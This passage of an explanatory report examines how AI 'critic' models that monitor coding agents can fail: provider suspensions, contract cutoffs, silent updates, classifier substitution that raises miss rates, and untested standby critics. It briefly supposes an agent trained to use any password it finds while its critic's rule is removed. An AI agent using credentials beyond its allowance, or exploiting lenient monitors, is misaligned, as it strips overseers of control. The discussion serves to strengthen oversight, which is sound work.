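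A second provider would have protected customers in this event, but so would a second Claude model. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that had prompted the government's action. If the government had applied the order to every American model with that ability, a customer using one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model might have lost both.

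### Cursor and the November deadline

A customer can also lose a model because of a dispute between two other companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, OpenAI gave notice on August 28, 2026, that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cutoff of November 12, the latest date the contract allowed, and said OpenAI would not supply future models before the cutoff. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms.

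The cutoff never happened. On November 12, OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. By early December, the product had been renamed Grok Build and OpenAI had signed a new agreement keeping its models in the product. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs.

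The proposed cutoff would have been much easier for a critic's developers to handle than the Fable 5 suspension, because they had 76 days to choose and test a replacement. But a critic that depended on OpenAI's models through Cursor would have missed new versions from August onwards. An agent from another provider could have been upgraded several times in that period, leaving the critic to check an agent it had never been tested with.

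According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), customers who connected Cursor to their own OpenAI account could have kept access for supported chat and agent requests, but not for background agents, automations or the command-line tool. These features most need a critic because people are least likely to be watching them. A critic that called OpenAI directly, outside Cursor, would not have depended on the contract.

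Cursor's co-founder said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of the product's model traffic. Share of traffic is a poor measure of how much damage a cutoff could do. A critic checks a small share of an agent's actions and produces very little output, so a customer that uses an OpenAI model as its critic might send OpenAI only a few percent of its traffic and still be unable to run any risky command without it.

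Meanwhile, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep increasing its computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). A user with a Claude agent and an OpenAI critic would therefore have lost the critic, while a user with Claude in both roles would have kept both. Using a second provider meant depending on a second commercial relationship, and that relationship broke down.

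### OpenAI's pause on tool use

After the September training incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to produce answers. The company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

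This pause concerned OpenAI's research, and no source reports that it disabled a customer's critic. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes research settings from those where customers use released models. A critic inside OpenAI that ran on one of the paused models would have stopped if it used tools. Codex's reviewer can use tools to run read-only checks. The pause might not have applied to a critic that only reads text and returns a verdict.

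If a provider ever imposed a similar pause on released models, its agents would stop because they can't act without tools. A customer could switch to another company's agent and keep the first company's text-only critic, but might not want to rely on that critic when its provider had just lost confidence in its own models. A critic from a second provider would still work, but it would have nothing to check while the agent was paused.

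### Changes that leave the critic running

A silent change is harder to plan for because the critic keeps returning verdicts in the same format, though its miss rate may have risen or fallen. The provider might replace the model but keep its name, reduce how long it reasons, or adjust the instructions it receives.

When one provider supplies both the agent and the critic, an update can change both at once, so the agent might start taking more risks just as the critic becomes more lenient. Two providers usually update their models at different times, which makes a change in the number of blocked actions easier to trace to one model. But the customer then has to track two companies' updates, and an update to either model can make earlier test results out of date.

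A developer can detect such changes by regularly sending the critic a fixed set of stored actions. The set has to be fairly large. With 50 harmful actions, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% adds only two or three misses, which chance could easily produce. With 400, it adds about 20, more than three times the normal random variation. The developer can also compare the verdicts to see which kinds of action the critic now treats differently. Many providers offer dated versions of their models that are meant to stay the same, but they eventually retire these too. A model with public weights that the developer runs on its own machines changes only when the developer changes it.

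Announced policy changes can be nearly as hard to follow. Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests for possible misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

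This matters for a critic because dangerous-looking commands are what it has to read. Suppose a developer had built a critic on Fable 5 and an agent proposed searching a server for passwords. The classifier might flag the critic's request, in which case Opus 4.8 would decide whether the agent could proceed. If a share *q* of harmful actions goes to the substitute, the overall miss rate is

(1 − *q*)*m*₁ + *q* *m*₂,

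where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates of the original model and the substitute. With invented rates of 5% and 12%, the overall rate is 5.7% if a tenth of harmful actions go to the substitute, but 9.2% if 60% do. A test made up mostly of ordinary overeager actions might trigger few substitutions and so give the lower figure, while real attacks trigger many more. The software should record which model gave each verdict.

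When Fable 5 returned, its terms of use also changed. Customers on several subscription plans could use it within their weekly limits only until July 7, after which they needed usage credits. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. A critic that had kept running on a standby model during the suspension could have switched back to Fable 5 and then stopped when the credits ran out.

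### One company's policy on both sides

A policy change has a wider effect when one company supplies both the agent and the critic. For example, a provider might decide that its agents may use any password they find in a project folder, train the agent to do so, and remove the critic's rule against it. The customer would see more finished tasks and fewer blocked actions, which would look like an improvement. A critic from another company would probably keep blocking these actions, and the sudden rise in blocks would alert the customer that something had changed.

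The rise in refusals might also be a nuisance. If the customer agrees with the agent's provider, someone has to change the second critic's rules, and until then the critic will refuse every such action. If the customer disagrees, the second critic has stopped something that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The customer makes the decision in either case.

Customers of a single provider can keep some of this control by editing the critic's policy, which OpenAI and Anthropic allow. OpenAI advises customers who want their own version to start by copying the whole default policy. The copy should stay the same when OpenAI changes the default, but the customer will miss any improvements unless someone adds them. A model update can also change how the critic interprets the same policy. The new model may treat a vague request as permission for an action that the old model would have blocked.

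### Failover in Cloudflare's code reviews

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with arrangements for replacing models. When a Cloudflare engineer submits a code change, up to seven AI reviewers check it for different kinds of problem, such as security or performance. A coordinating model removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the problems are and posts one comment. The system has reviewed tens of thousands of changes and can block a change from being merged into the main code.

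Cloudflare built the system from separate plugins so that it could change AI providers without rewriting the rest. One plugin manages the connection to the models, sorts them into tiers and sets up "failback chains", in which the software tries the next model when the preferred one fails. Another plugin fetches instructions that override which model a particular reviewer uses, so an engineer can replace a model that is causing problems centrally, without editing thousands of code projects.

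Cloudflare supports several providers, so failover between them is possible, but that doesn't mean its chains work that way. A chain could instead switch from a company's newest model to one of its older ones. That would help if the newest model were overloaded, but not if the company suspended the account. A chain across companies would help in both cases, as long as the shared gateway handling the requests still worked.

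The system also handles failures differently depending on what failed. If an optional template doesn't load, the review continues without it. If the software can't connect to the service that holds the code, the whole job stops. A critic of actions could work the same way. It could continue without an optional fact about a folder, but a deletion would not run without a verdict.

A code review can wait for a failed critic to be fixed more easily than a live agent can. A code change can sit in a queue for an hour while engineers fix the critic, but an agent moving a database may leave it unusable if the critic stops responding partway through. Before such a task begins, the software could check that both the critic and its standby are available, and have the agent prepare a way to undo completed steps.

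### A standby is a different critic

Engineers can replace a failed server with an identical one, but a critic from another provider may be much stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, even with the same instructions. The code reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta compared differed in this way.

Suppose the usual critic blocks 0.5% of harmless actions and the standby blocks 5%. The standby would block its twentieth harmless action after about 400 actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in total, so a similar system would go back to asking the user anyway. If the standby is too lenient, the agent keeps working and nobody notices. If it missed 40% of harmful actions instead of 10%, it would let through eight of the 20 harmful actions in the earlier example instead of two.

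A replacement critic therefore needs fresh testing before anyone relies on its verdicts, as people who doubt the value of a second provider point out. To estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, a developer needs roughly 385 harmful test actions, more than seven times the number in Anthropic's set of real cases. The test also has to use the same transcript format, rules and time limit as the live system, because a standby that takes ten seconds to give a good verdict is no use if the software times out after five.

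The customer can do this work in advance. The standby can judge a sample of live actions without being able to approve or block them, and the developer can examine the cases where it disagrees with the usual critic. This will show fairly quickly whether the standby blocks too much. It won't measure well how often the standby misses harmful actions, because such actions are rare, so the developer still needs the stored test set. The developer has to repeat both checks when either provider updates its model.

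How much testing a standby critic needs depends on how long it might be in use. In a typical year of short outages, it would check about one action in 200, and a customer could reasonably skip the testing and fail closed instead. In a suspension like Fable 5's, it would check every risky action for nearly three weeks. A customer with only an untested standby at that point could start by letting it approve actions that are easy to undo and sending the rest to a person who knows the system.

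### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators were dealing with dependence on outside suppliers before AI agents existed. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm signs a contract for a digital service that supports a critical or important function, it must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and weigh alternatives, such as using several suppliers, though the Act doesn't require a second one. The firm must also have an exit plan for these services and test it.

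The act covers digital and data services supplied on an ongoing basis. It doesn't single out AI models, but a model that a bank uses over the internet would normally count as such a service. The act's strictest duties would probably apply to a critic that checks customers' payments, but not to one that only checks whether a programmer's agent may delete old branches. A bank that relied on one provider's critic for payments would need a plan for losing it, and the suspension of Fable 5 suggests that the bank shouldn't count on any notice.

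DORA also allows European supervisors to oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors could therefore examine the cloud company that hosts a critic more directly than the developer that trained it.

These rules are mainly about whether a firm can keep operating. A bank could have a well-tested exit plan and still have a standby critic that makes the same mistakes as its usual one. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that makes recommendations but can't impose rules, has come closer to addressing this problem. Its November 2024 report on AI in finance listed reliance on a small number of suppliers as a risk, and warned that markets could move together more if many firms used the same models and data. That warning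 was about decisions such as trading and lending, but the same reasoning applies to critics. If hundreds of banks used one company's critic, a single bad update could make all of them approve the same kind of harmful payment.
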